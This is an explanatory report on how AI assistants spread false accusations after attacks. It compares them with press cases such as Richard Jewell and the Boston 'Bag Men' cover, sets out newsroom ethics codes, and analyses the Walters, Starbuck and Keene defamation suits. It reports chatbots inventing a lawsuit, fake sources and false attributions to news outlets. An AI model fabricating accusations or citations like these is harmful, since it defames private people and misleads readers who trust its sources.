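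Ostrovsky wrote on X that he had seen the fabricated images while being prepared for surgery and would not dignify the campaign with a response. By 18 December, another AI-altered picture was circulating that showed him without his bandage (Elmas, 2025, *Wounded Bondi survivor again being targeted with AI-generated images*). In June 2026, he told an Australian government inquiry into antisemitism about the abuse. In July, a Google executive told the same inquiry that a video repeating the lie met YouTube's standards and would stay online (McGuirk, 2026, *YouTube defends video that falsely claims Sydney massacre survivor is 'crisis actor'*). The inquiry is due to report in December 2026 (SBS News, 2026, *The antisemitism royal commission hearings are over. What happens now?*).

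### People falsely named as attackers

Social media users and, in one instance, a major broadcaster also falsely accused people of carrying out the attack. *False claims misidentify men as Bondi Beach shooters* (Wise, Atkinson and colleagues, 2025) traces the accusations against two innocent men and one invented person. None of the published accounts of the assistants' errors describes an assistant repeating any of these accusations, though it may have happened without being reported.

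Naveed Akram, a 30-year-old man in New South Wales, has the same name as the younger alleged attacker but had nothing to do with the shooting. Social media users found his Facebook page and spread his photograph, and the Australian Financial Review reports that CBS News picked up the false claim that he was the attacker. Police advised him to disable his social media accounts. He couldn't get help from X, so he posted a video explaining that he was the wrong man.

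His case is difficult for an assistant because he shares the alleged attacker's name, so even someone given the correct name may search for it and find the wrong profile. Once police had described the suspects, a careful assistant could have added that the alleged attacker was 24 and in hospital, and that photographs of an unconnected man with the same name were circulating.

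## Richard Jewell, the Boston Marathon and the rules newsrooms follow

Newspapers and broadcasters were accusing innocent people of attacks long before AI assistants existed, and their codes of ethics contain rules meant to prevent it. The best-known American case involved Richard Jewell, a 33-year-old security guard at the 1996 Olympic Games in Atlanta. His case is harder than Michael Mallinson's because the newspaper that first named him was right that the FBI suspected him, even though he was innocent.

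### Hero to suspect in three days

In the early hours of 27 July 1996, during a concert in Centennial Olympic Park, Jewell noticed an unattended knapsack under a bench and alerted a state investigator. It contained a bomb. Jewell helped move people away before it exploded, killing one person and injuring more than 100. Another victim died of a heart attack while running from the scene. *Bryant v. Cox Enterprises, Inc* (Dillard, 2011), a Georgia Court of Appeals opinion, credits Jewell with saving countless lives.

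Reporters treated Jewell as a hero until 30 July, when *The Atlanta Journal-Constitution* ran the headline "FBI suspects 'hero' guard may have planted bomb". The article cited no official source. CNN then reported the article's contents, and for the next 88 days reporters camped outside the apartment where Jewell was looking after his mother. On 26 October the Justice Department made an unusual announcement that Jewell, who had never been charged, was no longer a suspect. Eric Rudolph later admitted planting the bomb and is serving a life sentence.

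### Why the newspaper won

Jewell sued several news organisations. All of them settled except the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (*Georgia's highest court won't review Jewell libel case*). NBC paid him $500,000 while standing by its story. The case against the newspaper lasted 15 years, and his estate continued it after he died in 2007.

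The Georgia Court of Appeals first had to decide what level of fault Jewell had to prove. Johnson (2001), in *Atlanta Journal-Constitution v. Jewell*, held that he was a limited-purpose public figure. In the three days before the newspaper named him, he had given ten interviews, praising the emergency crews and encouraging people to keep coming to the Games. Jewell said he had done this to oblige his employer, but the court considered how his conduct would appear to a reasonable observer and concluded that he had taken a prominent part in a public debate about whether the park was safe. Johnson added that even if Jewell hadn't volunteered, he was an involuntary public figure, although the Supreme Court had called such people exceedingly rare in *Gertz*. Jewell therefore had to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, whereas a private person need only show that negligence was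 more likely than not.

That is a harsh result for a man who became known for finding a bomb and then answered questions about it. He had spoken about safety in the park, and the newspaper reported that he might be a murderer. The court connected the two by reasoning that his background and motives were relevant to how much the public should believe him. An assistant need not follow this reasoning. When a rescuer gives interviews, it is reasonable to discuss what he said and did, but the interviews leave him no better able to withstand a false accusation of murder.

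The court then had to decide whether the articles were false. Jewell's side argued that reporting investigators' belief in his guilt amounted to accusing him. Dillard read each article as a whole and disagreed. Between them, the articles of 1 and 4 August reported that nobody had charged Jewell, that a neighbour scoffed at the idea of his guilt, and that the man who phoned in a warning had no apparent accent while Jewell had a Southern drawl. A Justice Department inquiry found that Jewell had become the principal suspect by the end of 29 July. The court therefore found the articles "substantially true at the time they were published". Georgia's Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

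The newspaper had printed two versions of the 1 August article, one reporting that investigators believed Jewell "may have planted" the bomb and the other omitting the words "may have". The court held that this made no legal difference, but it matters considerably to readers, and a model condensing an article can easily drop those two words. By the time of the 4 August article, the evidence suggested that Jewell could not have made the warning call, and one of the reporters later admitted that she had doubted he made it. The article still repeated that investigators "have said" they believed he did, a statement that can remain accurate long after the belief is no longer reasonable.

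### What an accurate report did to Jewell

Attributing the suspicion to investigators protected the newspaper in court but did very little for Jewell. His widow, Dana Jewell, met him about two years after the bombing. She told WSB-TV in *Richard Jewell’s wife remembers late husband, getting his name cleared* (2026) that she, like many others, had thought he was guilty until she got to know him. Strangers kept telling him to his face that he had done it and should be put to death.

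Readers had some reason to suspect Jewell, since the FBI was investigating him and they could reasonably assume that agents knew more than they had made public. But readers couldn't examine the FBI's evidence, and much of what the newspaper printed was a psychological profile of a lone bomber who wants to be a hero. Under that profile, finding the bomb and helping move people away from it became reasons to suspect him.

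There is still a serious case for publishing. The FBI spent weeks investigating the wrong man, and the public has an interest in knowing how the FBI treats people. If reporters always waited for charges, investigators could pursue someone for months without outside scrutiny. Newsrooms could hardly stay silent about Jewell once two dozen agents were searching his home in front of television cameras.

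On 30 July, though, the newspaper could still have protected Jewell by leaving out both his name and his role, and reporting that the FBI was looking at several people and had charged nobody. FBI spokesmen did say repeatedly that they had other suspects. Readers would have lost little useful information, and Jewell would have kept his good name for at least another day. Leaving out only his name would have achieved nothing, because only one guard had found the bomb. Likewise, an assistant that withholds a person's name but gives their job, street and age fails to protect them.

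### Boston, 2013

On 15 April 2013, two bombs near the finish line of the Boston Marathon killed three people and injured more than 260. Investigators asked the public for photographs. A journalist who had watched users of Reddit, 4chan and other forums told GBH (2013) that they went through the same pictures looking for people with backpacks or people they thought looked like terrorists. Investigators released photographs of the real suspects partly to stop the rumours.

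On 18 April, the day the FBI released those photographs, the *New York Post* filled its front page with a picture of two spectators under the headline "Bag Men". A smaller line described them as people federal agents were seeking. Neither had anything to do with the bombing. They were 16 and 24 years old, and their bags held running gear. They had gone to the police when they saw their pictures circulating, and police had cleared them the day before the front page appeared, according to Courthouse News. The *Post* did not print their names and said there was "no direct evidence linking them to the crime", as Insurance Journal (2014) reports. These precautions did little to protect them because the large photograph showed their faces.

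Both sued the *Post*, which argued that its article was a privileged news report and contained nothing false. In March 2014 a Massachusetts judge let the defamation claim go ahead because a reasonable reader could take the page to imply that the two were the bombers or that investigators suspected them. She dismissed their privacy claim because the picture showed them at a public event. The parties later settled on undisclosed terms, according to CBS News' *Settlement Reached In New York Post 'Bag Men' Cover*, so no court decided whether the newspaper was liable.

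Both newspapers relied on what investigators supposedly thought. In Atlanta, investigators did suspect Jewell on the day the story ran, but in Boston the police had already dropped their suspicion by the time of publication. An assistant that repeats an earlier report of a suspicion needs to check whether investigators still hold it.

Online sleuths also falsely accused a 22-year-old student who had been missing for a month. At about 3 a.m. on 19 April, users began posting that police had named him over their radio, though there is no record that they did. The supposed broadcast made a guess appear to come from an authoritative source, as Grok's invented citations did after the Kirk shooting. The student's sister told GBH that she received 58 calls from the media between 3:00 and 4:11 that morning. The Christian Science Monitor reported that police later that month identified a body from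 the water in Providence, Rhode Island, as his, and he never had a chance to answer the accusation.

Reddit's general manager apologised publicly. But according to BuzzFeed News' *Reddit Apologizes For "Fueling Online Witch Hunts"*, he doubted that closing the forum set up to find the bombers would have helped the student, because the main discussion accusing the student was elsewhere on the site. Similarly, an assistant that blocks one unreliable forum may still find the same accusation in other places.

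### What the codes require

The Georgia court left much to editors' judgment. Several of the Journal-Constitution's copy editors had objected to a column comparing Jewell with a convicted killer, but managers published it, and the court found that it was opinion no reasonable reader would take as fact. Codes of ethics are meant to guide editors in such decisions where the law does not.

The Society of Professional Journalists' *Code* (2024) is the web edition of a text from 2014. The society's code is voluntary, but hundreds of American newsrooms have adopted or adapted it. Under it, journalists should verify information before releasing it, and "neither speed nor format excuses inaccuracy". They should take special care not to oversimplify when they summarise a story, and summarising is most of what an assistant does with news. They should also try diligently to let people respond to allegations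 of wrongdoing, and keep correcting a story for as long as it runs.

In 2014 the Society of Professional Journalists advised journalists to "consider the implications of identifying criminal suspects before they face legal charges." This requires thought but doesn't forbid naming them. The society also said that private people should have more control over information about themselves than public figures do, and that a legal right to obtain information is different from an ethical reason to publish it.

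In January 2026, a member of the committee revising the code suggested in the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Updating an Unenforceable Ethics Code in a Skeptical Age* (2026) that it should also address the presumption of innocence and advise newsrooms to limit their use of police mug shots and footage of officers leading suspects past cameras. The society's members approved a revised code that October, with 93 percent in favour, according to SPJ Colorado Pro Chapter's *SPJ revises its Code of Ethics as journalism faces new challenges* (2026).

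Britain's Editors' Code is more specific, and its regulator, the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), can require member newspapers and magazines to publish corrections. The accuracy clause covers false statements, misleading images and headlines that the text doesn't support. Editors must correct significant errors promptly and with due prominence, and must distinguish comment and conjecture from fact. They should generally not identify relatives or friends of someone accused of a crime without their consent, unless they are genuinely relevant to the story. Editors should also generally avoid naming a child under 18 who has been arrested but has not yet appeared in a youth court, with exceptions such as when the name is already public. A 16-year-old whom police have questioned and cleared, as in Boston, has at least as strong a claim to protection as a child who has been arrested.

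Neither code flatly prohibits naming an adult before charge, although British privacy law and German press law restrict such reports more tightly than American law does. Under a stricter rule adopted in 2021, the news agency AP does not name suspects, even after an arrest, in brief reports of minor crimes that it does not expect to follow up. If prosecutors dropped such a case, AP would probably never report it, but the original story would stay online and the person might lose a job because of it.

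The Editors' Code requires reporters to approach victims and the bereaved with sympathy and discretion, and editors to handle publication sensitively. Under a separate code from the regulator Ofcom, British broadcasters should not press people in distress for interviews, and should take care not to identify the dead until it is clear that the next of kin know. They must justify any exception. *Tragedies & Journalists*, a 2003 guide from the Dart Center for Journalism and Trauma, gives more practical advice. Reporters can say they are sorry for a person's loss but should never claim to know how the person feels. They should ask about the life of the person who died, and check facts with the family before publishing. When an assistant later describes a victim, it can give the age and occupation that the family has released without adding a theory about why the victim was there.

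### Five questions, and two newspapers' answers

An editor deciding on deadline whether to name someone can reduce most of these rules to five questions. The table applies them to the two front-page stories.

| Question | Atlanta, 30 July 1996 | Boston, 18 April 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Who says so? | Sources the newspaper did not identify | The newspaper, on what investigators wanted; police had already cleared both people |
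| Has anyone charged the person? | No | No |
| Does the public need the name? | It needed to know about the investigation; the case for naming him that day was weak | No, and printing their faces identified them anyway |
| Has the person had a chance to answer? | Jewell denied it to reporters that afternoon | The 16-year-old came home from a track meet to find reporters who showed him the front page |
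| Can the newspaper correct it? | It could report that the FBI had cleared him, 88 days later | It could print a correction, but not recall the copies already sold |

### Which questions an assistant can apply

An assistant can open twenty reports within seconds and look for the source behind each one. In July 1996 it would have found both CNN and the Journal-Constitution reporting the suspicion, and by reading carefully it would have seen that CNN was repeating the newspaper. The same check would have exposed the Crabtree story after the Bondi attack. Anonymous sources are harder to check. An editor can ask a reporter who the source is and how that person knows, but an assistant sees only the published sentence, so it should keep the attribution as weak as it was in the report. "One newspaper reports this without naming a source" would have accurately described the first Jewell article.

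An AI assistant can usually find out whether prosecutors have charged someone, provided it doesn't confuse charges with other police actions. Police may question or detain a person, or call them a "person of interest", without charging them. The assistant must also check the article's date, since police may have released the person after it appeared.

Whether the public needs the name is a matter of judgment. An editor has to make that judgment once for all readers, but an assistant can take into account what each reader asked. Someone who asks whether it is safe to go back to the park needs to know whether police are still looking for a bomber, not the name of a man they have questioned. If the reader has already typed the name, the assistant can still decline to add an address or a photograph. It usually can't tell why the reader is asking, because an employer or an angry neighbour may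 use the same words as someone who is curious.

Assistants fall furthest short of newsroom practice in seeking comment. An assistant usually can't telephone the subject when someone expects an answer in seconds. Reporters make that call partly as a courtesy, but also to check the story, since the subject may have been in another city, as Mallinson was. An assistant can search for a statement the subject has already made, and should include any it finds. For a private person there may be nothing to find in the first hours, and the absence of a denial is not evidence of guilt.

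Having assistants call people for comment would be a poor solution. The student's sister received nearly one media call a minute in the middle of the night, and thousands of assistants seeking comment at once would be worse. It is better for an assistant to rely on reporters who have already sought comment, which means it should not be the first to publish an accusation against a private person. If no reporter has been willing to put their name to an accusation, the assistant is in a worse position than any of them to make it. Reporters sometimes publish without a reply, for example when they cover a court hearing, and an assistant can summarise those reports.

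A newspaper can print a correction where its readers will see it, but an assistant answers one reader at a time and may never interact with that reader again. AP's reason for leaving out names in minor cases applies fairly strongly here, because an assistant that names a suspect on Tuesday usually has no arrangement to tell the same reader on Friday that police have released him. A developer could add a correction to the saved conversation or send a notice, but a reader who has closed the page may not look at either.

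In assistants' defense, they write each answer afresh. An old newspaper article stays in the archive with its original headline, and someone who finds it years later may read nothing else. An assistant can check again every time, and from the evening of 26 October 1996 it could have told everyone who asked about Jewell that the Justice Department had cleared him. No newspaper can update every copy that quickly. This advantage would have left fewer people still believing the story about Jewell years later.

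But it depends on the assistant actually looking. Jewell complained of about 19 articles in the Journal-Constitution alone, and an assistant that gave each retrieved page equal weight could find the accusation far more often than the announcement that ended it. An assistant can also answer well once and badly later, as Grok did with the Crabtree story. Updated answers help only people who ask after the update. Someone who asked about Jewell on 31 July, and decided that night not to hire him, would have had no reason to ask again in October.

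## Walters, Starbuck and Keene: the American defamation suits

Richard Jewell's lawsuit depended on what reporters and editors knew when they published. No one at an AI developer reads an assistant's answer before the user does, and American courts have only begun to decide how that affects the developer's liability. One suit, *Walters v. OpenAI*, ended in a judgment for OpenAI. In 2026, judges let *Starbuck v. Google* and *Keene v. Google* go forward without deciding whether Google had defamed anyone.

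### Walters v. OpenAI

On 3 May 2023, the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun rights group, sued the attorney general of Washington state over an investigation by his office. Frederick Riehl, who edits a website about guns and sat on the foundation's board, asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) reconstructs the exchange from his chat logs. Riehl first pasted passages of the complaint, and ChatGPT summarised them accurately. He then started a new conversation and pasted only a link. ChatGPT replied that it had no internet access and couldn't read documents. Riehl kept asking, and it eventually summarised a lawsuit that didn't exist, in which the foundation accused Mark Walters, a radio host who campaigns for gun rights, of embezzling its money. The accusation was false, and Walters had no part in the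 real lawsuit.

Riehl was using GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model that could not go online and had little information about events after 2021. It worked from the complaint's real text when Riehl provided it, but made up a summary when he gave it a link it could not open. Riehl was unusually well placed to catch the error because he had read a press release about the lawsuit, had the complaint in front of him and had been friends with Walters for more than a decade. He confirmed within an hour and a half that the summary was wrong, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025).

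Walters sued anyway, and in May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason of Georgia granted OpenAI summary judgment, so the company won without a trial. Tedone (2026) notes in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* that any one of the court's three grounds would have been enough.

The first was that no reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken the summary as fact. ChatGPT had just told him it couldn't open the link, OpenAI had warned him several times about errors, and he knew from experience that ChatGPT could give "flat-out fictional" answers. He also admitted that he hadn't believed the summary.

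The second ground was fault. Cason found that Walters was at least a limited-purpose public figure on gun rights, so he had to prove actual malice. She also held that he had not shown even negligence, because he offered no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done differently. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors, and Walters did not rebut him. Walters argued that it was negligent to release a product known to invent things. Cason rejected this argument because it would make developers liable for every error, however careful they had been.

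Finally, Walters conceded under oath that the summary had not harmed him. Courts often presume harm when someone falsely accuses a person of a crime, but his testimony rebutted that presumption. He couldn't get punitive damages either, because Georgia law requires a plaintiff to request a correction first and he had not.

If Riehl had known nothing about the lawsuit, believed the summary and warned a radio station that then dropped Walters's programme, Walters would have had a real loss to show. The ruling on damages would then have been very different. The first ground would also have been weaker, though it might have survived. Cason considered both what Riehl believed and what a reasonable person given the same warnings would have believed, and only Riehl's belief would have changed. The ruling on fault would have stayed the same, because a reader's belief is not evidence of how carefully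 OpenAI built its product. Walters would probably still have lost unless he had found an expert of his own.

*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, calls the suit so weak that it offers only limited lessons, but identifies two worrying implications. If a general warning about errors is enough to defeat a claim, no such claim can succeed, because every developer can display such a warning. And if courts measure care by industry practice, OpenAI will nearly always pass, because the largest company more or less sets that practice.

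The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends the result in *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025). If a journalist publishes an assistant's false claim, the injured person has a better chance of winning against the newspaper than against the assistant's developer. That arrangement is sensible when a professional stands between the assistant and the public, as Riehl did, but if a woman asks a chatbot whether her neighbour attacked a street market, the neighbour has no newspaper to sue.

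### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, an American activist and filmmaker, complained to Google for nearly two years before he sued. In December 2023 he posted on X that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, was producing falsehoods about him. A Google employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024, after Google had merged Bard into Gemini, he complained publicly again, and the employee replied that she had tried to help without success and had just resigned. On 31 July and 12 August 2025, Starbuck sent letters that reached Google's legal department.

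Starbuck's suit against Google concerns 22 later outputs, which Adams (2026) lists by date in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. The first five came on 14 August, two days after the second letter, and the last on 17 October, five days before he sued. Most of them falsely accused him of crimes or sexual misconduct. Four repeated a false claim that he was involved in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Starbuck alleges that the chatbots also invented sources. Google does not argue that any of the 22 outputs was true. Brittain (2025) reported for Reuters that the company told the court Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to produce them and had not named anyone they misled.

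Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case on 24 July 2026. Google had objected, among other things, that Starbuck had not shown publication because he had not said who received the outputs. Adams pointed to two people who had approached Starbuck in 2025 about things they had seen in Google's AI tools. Starbuck's lawyer conceded at the hearing that finding them again could be a problem later.

Adams also relied on a claim that Google's AI had given false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users, a figure that came from the AI itself. Google objected that Starbuck could hardly accuse the AI of constant fabrication and also rely on its figure, but Adams held that the number was possible, which was enough at this stage. The figure is very weak evidence, because a chatbot doesn't normally have access to records of what it has told other people, and a model can easily invent an exact number.

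Google also argued that its disclaimers would have stopped any reasonable reader from relying on the outputs. Starbuck's complaint did not mention a disclaimer, and nobody had shown the court which warning each reader saw, so Adams left the question for later. *Walters* didn't help Google, because the Georgia court had ruled only after both sides had gathered evidence. Adams added that Delaware law does not require proof that a reader believed the statement, so Riehl's disbelief would not have settled the matter there.

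Both sides accepted for the purposes of the motion that Starbuck is a public figure, so he will eventually have to prove that particular people at Google who were responsible for the outputs acted with actual malice. Neither side had given Adams the two letters, but she reasoned that they might have listed the same falsehoods and might have reached people who could have stopped them and did nothing. She also counted as evidence of malice an output that described the AI as having a "deliberate, engineered" bias against people whom Google executives disliked. That output deserves no more trust than the user count, since models often give the answer a leading question suggests. The letters could be much better evidence, depending on what Starbuck wrote. If he complained only that Google's AI was lying about him, Google would not have known from the letters which statements to stop.

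The ruling only allows Starbuck's suit to continue. At this stage, Delaware judges ask whether the plaintiff could conceivably win, assuming the facts alleged are true. Google had also accepted, for this motion only, that an AI output can be defamatory, so Adams did not have to decide that question. Starbuck's earlier suit against Meta over its AI settled in 2025 without a ruling on these questions.

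### Keene v. Google

James Keene is an author and television producer. In the 1990s he pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy, then informed for the FBI in prison against a suspected serial killer in exchange for a pardon. He told the story in a memoir, which Apple TV adapted as the series *Black Bird*. In May 2025, people who searched for "Jimmy Keene net worth" saw AI Overviews containing the false claim that Keene was serving a life sentence, in one case for murder. Each Overview linked to a Wikipedia page that did not contain this claim. The system had probably confused Keene with the man he informed on, much as Copilot had mistaken the court reporter Martin Bernklau for a criminal.

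Keene complained to Google three times that spring and summer, and alleges that Google apologised and blamed its AI. On 14 September 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin let him proceed over the life-sentence statements, but not over another Overview about a conviction for drug trafficking. The guilty plea is a likely reason for excluding the latter. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) quotes the decision at length.

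Google had argued that its disclaimers meant ordinary users would not believe an AI Overview conveyed facts, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026). Keene's lawyers had run test searches and said they saw no disclaimer, so Durkin treated its presence as a disputed fact. Google then argued that anyone could have checked the linked Wikipedia page. Durkin answered that many ordinary users would have no reason to, because a citation makes the statement look like a summary of verifiable facts. This reasoning matters for every assistant that cites sources, because a link protects only the readers who open it and falsely reassures the rest.

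Durkin also said *Walters* was different because Riehl had chosen to use a chatbot that he knew made things up, while a person who types a name into Google wants facts. Durkin quoted Google's promise that search would connect people with "relevant and reliable information". Current assistants are closer to the situation in *Keene* than to the one in *Walters*. Riehl got a message that GPT-3.5 could not read his link, whereas a current chatbot with retrieval will open the page and cite it.

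Durkin's ruling is also preliminary, but Keene had to meet a somewhat higher standard than Starbuck because federal courts require a claim to be plausible, while Delaware courts require only that it be conceivable.

The dispute has since turned to what Google did after Keene complained. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes the amended complaint he filed on 14 October 2026. Keene alleges that on 15 June 2026, more than a year after his first complaint, an Overview again falsely stated that he was serving life in a North Carolina prison, in nearly the same words as one from 2025. He also objects to several later Overviews about his drug case, two of which he dates to the fortnight after Durkin's ruling. These are weaker grounds than the false claim about a life sentence, because they partly concern how serious his real offence was.

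According to Bot Mutiny, the court treats Keene as a limited public figure who must prove actual malice, and he argues that seventeen months without a proper fix prove it. The delay might prove it if Google did nothing. If Google's engineers tried to block the falsehood and it came back in another form, that would suggest a limit of the technology, or perhaps carelessness, but not recklessness about the truth. Google's internal records should show which it was. Google had not answered the amended complaint when Bot Mutiny reported on it, the day after it was filed.

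Two other claimants may find it easier to show harm. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google over an AI Overview that falsely reported that the state had sued the company. The case moved to federal court. In July 2025 the company asked for it to be returned to state court, and that request was still undecided when Lambert described the case in *Defamation in the AI Age*. In Canada, a First Nation cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after an AI Overview falsely described him as a sex offender, and he is suing Google.

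### Liability after notice, and for careless design

Starbuck and Keene both rely on an idea that the law professor Eugene Volokh set out in *Large Libel Models* in 2023, after ChatGPT invented a guilty plea in answer to one of his questions. A developer can't know in advance which people its model will defame, so it will rarely have actual malice when it releases the model. Once someone notifies the company of a specific falsehood, it knows about the problem, and Volokh tentatively argues that refusing to act may then meet the actual malice standard. In practice, companies would have to run what he calls a "notice-and-blocking" system, loosely modelled on the way websites take down material after a copyright complaint.

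Blocking a false claim in a model's answers is harder than deleting a file from a website, because the model writes each answer afresh and the developer must recognise the falsehood in whatever words it next appears. A filter for one sentence would miss a paraphrase, and a filter for a name would remove true statements along with false ones. After the Bondi attack, for example, blocking the name Naveed Akram would have protected the innocent man who has that name, but it would also have stopped an assistant from naming the alleged attacker. A better filter would compare the meaning of each draft answer about the person with the complaint. Even that might miss a new accusation, and most of Starbuck's 22 outputs were different from one another.

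Volokh's second proposal is more useful to private people because it does not depend on notice. It treats careless design as a kind of negligence. The Volokh Conspiracy's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* compares such designs to defective products. Someone injured by a badly designed ladder has to prove only that a reasonable manufacturer would have designed it better, not that the manufacturer knew it would collapse under them. An assistant might, for instance, check that a quotation appears in the source it names before showing it to the user. That check would have caught the false Reuters quotation in Volokh's own test, and a similar check on attributions would have caught Grok's false claim that CNN and *The New York Times* had confirmed the rumour about Michael Mallinson.

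In *The First Stab Theory*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh writes that perhaps the best argument for protecting AI companies from liability is that their output gives people a useful first attempt at their research, which they can then check. This is persuasive for a student who is starting an essay and has a library, but much less so an hour after an attack, when a user who wants to check an accusation may find only the rumour it came from. An assistant can also give a useful first answer without an accusation, such as that the police have not named anyone.

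Cost is a more serious objection. The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability* acknowledges that allowing any claims will lead to many more, sound or not. A developer facing thousands of claims might stop its assistant from discussing named people at all, and users would lose accurate reporting about officials as well as rumours about private people. Jurors would also have to judge which designs were technically feasible, as they already do with cars and medicines.

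People can also give notice dishonestly. A fraudster can just as easily complain about an accurate report of his conviction, and a company that is liable only for ignoring complaints has a strong reason to give in. It could reduce this problem by asking complainants to identify the statement and give some evidence, and by checking official records before blocking anything. But checking takes time and staff, and while news is unfolding there may be no record yet.

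In *Negligent AI Speech*, Jane Bambauer, another law professor, examines the prior question of when developers owe anyone a duty of care. She points out that people have always given each other bad advice and wrong information on a very large scale, and that courts have spent three decades adapting the law to the internet. Treating every careless sentence from a machine as grounds for a lawsuit would discard much of that work. Defamation is a narrower case, with its own long-standing rules for false statements about identifiable people. In *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, Volokh (2024) argues that those rules still apply to AI output, even though the First Amendment probably protects it in general.

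### What a private person would have to prove

Most plaintiffs so far are public figures or companies. None of the suits described here came from a private person whom an assistant had falsely accused of a crime in the first hours of a news story. The aerospace educator Jeffery Battle was probably the closest to a private person, and his case went to arbitration. Well-known people are more likely to look themselves up, and they have money for lawyers and followers who send them screenshots. The courts have therefore said little about private people, who have the strongest legal position because most states require them to prove only negligence.

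Suppose an assistant had told the woman from the street market example that her neighbour, the bookkeeper, was the attacker. To sue, he must find out about the answer and then get evidence of it from her account or the developer's servers. She may have deleted it, or may not want to help a man she has just suspected of murder. A court can order the developer to search its records, but only once he has started a case and can give some reason to think the answer exists. UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025) notes that claimants have only two years from publication to sue in Florida and one in the United Kingdom.

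He would have a stronger argument than Walters that a reasonable reader would take the answer as fact. His neighbour had no inside knowledge and no court document to compare the answer with, and the assistant had just searched the web for her. A warning that AI can make mistakes would give her no more reason to doubt this answer than any other.

The bookkeeper could have trouble proving harm. The woman who asked the assistant about him already suspected him because of the van and the three posts, so the developer could argue that the assistant's answer changed nothing. He would need to separate the damage the answer did from the damage the rumour was already doing. He could do that if she testified that she had been unsure until she asked, or that she forwarded the answer to one of his clients, who then left him. Without such evidence, he might be unable to prove a loss, even if the accusation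 was false and the developer was careless. The Supreme Court in *Gertz* allowed compensation for humiliation and mental anguish, but he would still have to show that this answer caused them.

Negligence would probably decide the case. Walters failed because he challenged the release of ChatGPT as a whole and offered no evidence of a better way to run it. The bookkeeper could argue more narrowly that a reasonable developer would not let an assistant name a private person as an attacker when neither officials nor reliable reporters had done so. Developers can no longer call such a mistake unforeseeable, because Grok's summary named the wrong man after the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the Mallinson case was reported around the world. The precaution also withholds little from users, since the assistant can still tell them everything the police have announced.

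The developer would reply that it had trained the model to do this, that its assistant makes fewer such mistakes than its rivals, and that no precaution works every time. All of that could be true, but whether it is a defence depends on how a court measures reasonable care. Georgia compares a publisher with others in its profession, which favours a developer that follows industry practice. Elsewhere in negligence law, a court can find an entire industry careless. In 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, although few tugs carried radios at the time. If courts take that approach to assistants, the bookkeeper's best available evidence that a safer design was feasible would be a rival assistant that answered the same question correctly that morning.

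### Reports of records and reports of accusations

The fair report privilege protects accurate accounts of official records so that people can learn what courts and police are doing without every reporter having to prove the allegations. If the police had announced the bookkeeper's arrest, an assistant could have summarised the announcement accurately, and the privilege would generally have protected its developer even if the police had released him the next day.

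*Walters* shows how easily an assistant can fall outside the privilege. ChatGPT was supposed to be summarising a court complaint, which is the kind of document the privilege covers. An accurate summary would have been protected if the foundation had really accused Walters, but it had made no such accusation. Smaller errors can matter too, such as saying that prosecutors have charged a man whom police have only questioned. Combining sources is also risky, because if the police announce the arrest of "a local man" and the assistant adds the bookkeeper's name from three posts, the police statement gives no protection for the name.

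Neutral reportage, the privilege for neutral reports of accusations, is narrower still, and most courts that have considered it have rejected it. It comes from a 1977 federal appeals court decision about a *New York Times* article reporting that the National Audubon Society, a conservation group, had accused several scientists of dishonesty. The court reasoned that when a prominent, responsible organisation makes a serious charge against public figures, the public has an interest in knowing about it whether or not the charge is true.

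Suppose a senator names the bookkeeper as the attacker. Her statement during a crisis is news, and readers may want to judge whether she behaved responsibly. But the bookkeeper is still a private person, so the 1977 rule would not cover the report. An assistant can serve both readers and the bookkeeper by leaving out his name and reporting that the senator accused a local man without giving evidence, and that police had named nobody.

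### Whether Section 230 protects text an assistant writes

Section 230 would make most of these questions irrelevant if it applied, but it covers only information that someone else provided. Under the statute, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information counts as a provider of it. A company that is partly responsible for a sentence can therefore lose protection for it, even if the raw material came from elsewhere.

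A developer could argue that its model only rearranges what other people wrote. That argument would have been hopeless in Walters, because nobody had written the accusation before ChatGPT did. It is stronger where the assistant retrieves a rumour and repeats it, since the defamatory part came from somebody else. Courts often ask whether the service materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. An assistant that turned three guesses into "he was the attacker" would itself have removed the doubt, and Grok itself added the false attribution when it credited the Mallinson rumour to major news outlets.

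The Supreme Court has not decided whether Section 230 covers text generated by AI. During a 2023 argument about YouTube's recommendations, Justice Gorsuch suggested that it would not, but his remark is not binding. First Amendment Watch's *Eugene Volokh on Section 230, Generative AI and the First Amendment* discusses the issue at more length. OpenAI's brief in *Walters* does not list Section 230 among the statutes it relied on, and the statute was not one of Google's three arguments for dismissing Starbuck's case. The companies' lawyers may have doubted that the defense would work, or may not have wanted to risk losing on it when they had other ways to win. Neither private people nor developers should assume that the statute rules out a claim.

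### Why notice often comes too late

Notice works best for a falsehood that lasts. Keene could complain in May 2025 because the false claim about a life sentence was still appearing, and if it returned in June 2026, the delay is his best evidence. In unfolding news, most of the harm may happen within two days. Mallinson learned of the rumour within hours, and by the second morning officials had named somebody else. To stop even half the damage, he would have had to find out which assistants were repeating the rumour, work out where to complain about each one, and get an answer from every company overnight.

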